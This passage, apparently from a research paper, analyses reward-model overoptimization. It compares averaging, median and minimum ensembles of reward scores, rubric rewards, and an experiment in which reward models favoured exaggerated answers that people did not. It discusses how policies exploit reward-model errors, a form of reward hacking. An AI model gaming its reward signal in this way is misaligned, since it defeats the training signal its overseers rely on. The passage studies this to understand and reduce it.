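Comparing the average with the median is more informative. For five independent Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, the median has a variance of 0.41 and the average 0.60. For Gaussian errors with variance 1, the median has the larger variance, at 0.29 compared with 0.20 for the average. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between ways of combining scores, with the average usually at or near the top and the minimum generally worse. Afrin and Shihab compared six methods on grade-school math problems, including the minimum but not the median, and none clearly selected better answers than the average. That test was weak because only about 3% of the language model's answers were right. Both results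 are consistent with light-tailed errors, or with errors that the reward models share, but they come from best-of-n with at most 64 samples.

The noisy-label experiment by Coste and colleagues went much further, and the minimum beat the average. Separate heavy-tailed errors would produce this result, but so would noisier scores for bad answers. In the 0-or-1 example, taking the minimum of five Gaussian scores lowers the scores of good answers by 1.16 on average and those of bad answers by 1.74, which widens the gap from 1 to 1.58. Adding the median to the same experiment would help distinguish the two explanations, since it resists extreme scores but does not lower the scores of bad answers in this way.

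The rubric experiments more directly rule out enormous scores as the cause of overoptimization. Every rubric gives scores between 0 and 1, yet policies trained on the initial rubrics still peaked early and declined. Revising the rubrics delayed the decline without changing that range, so the benefit must come from changing which answers score highly.

The clearest evidence that error depends on quality comes from measuring the errors, not from repairing them. When Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated a feature of an answer, reward models tended to prefer the exaggerated version while people slightly preferred the original, so in these pairs the score tended to rise as quality fell. Because the researchers created the exaggerated answers deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often a base policy writes such answers or how many of them optimization would select.
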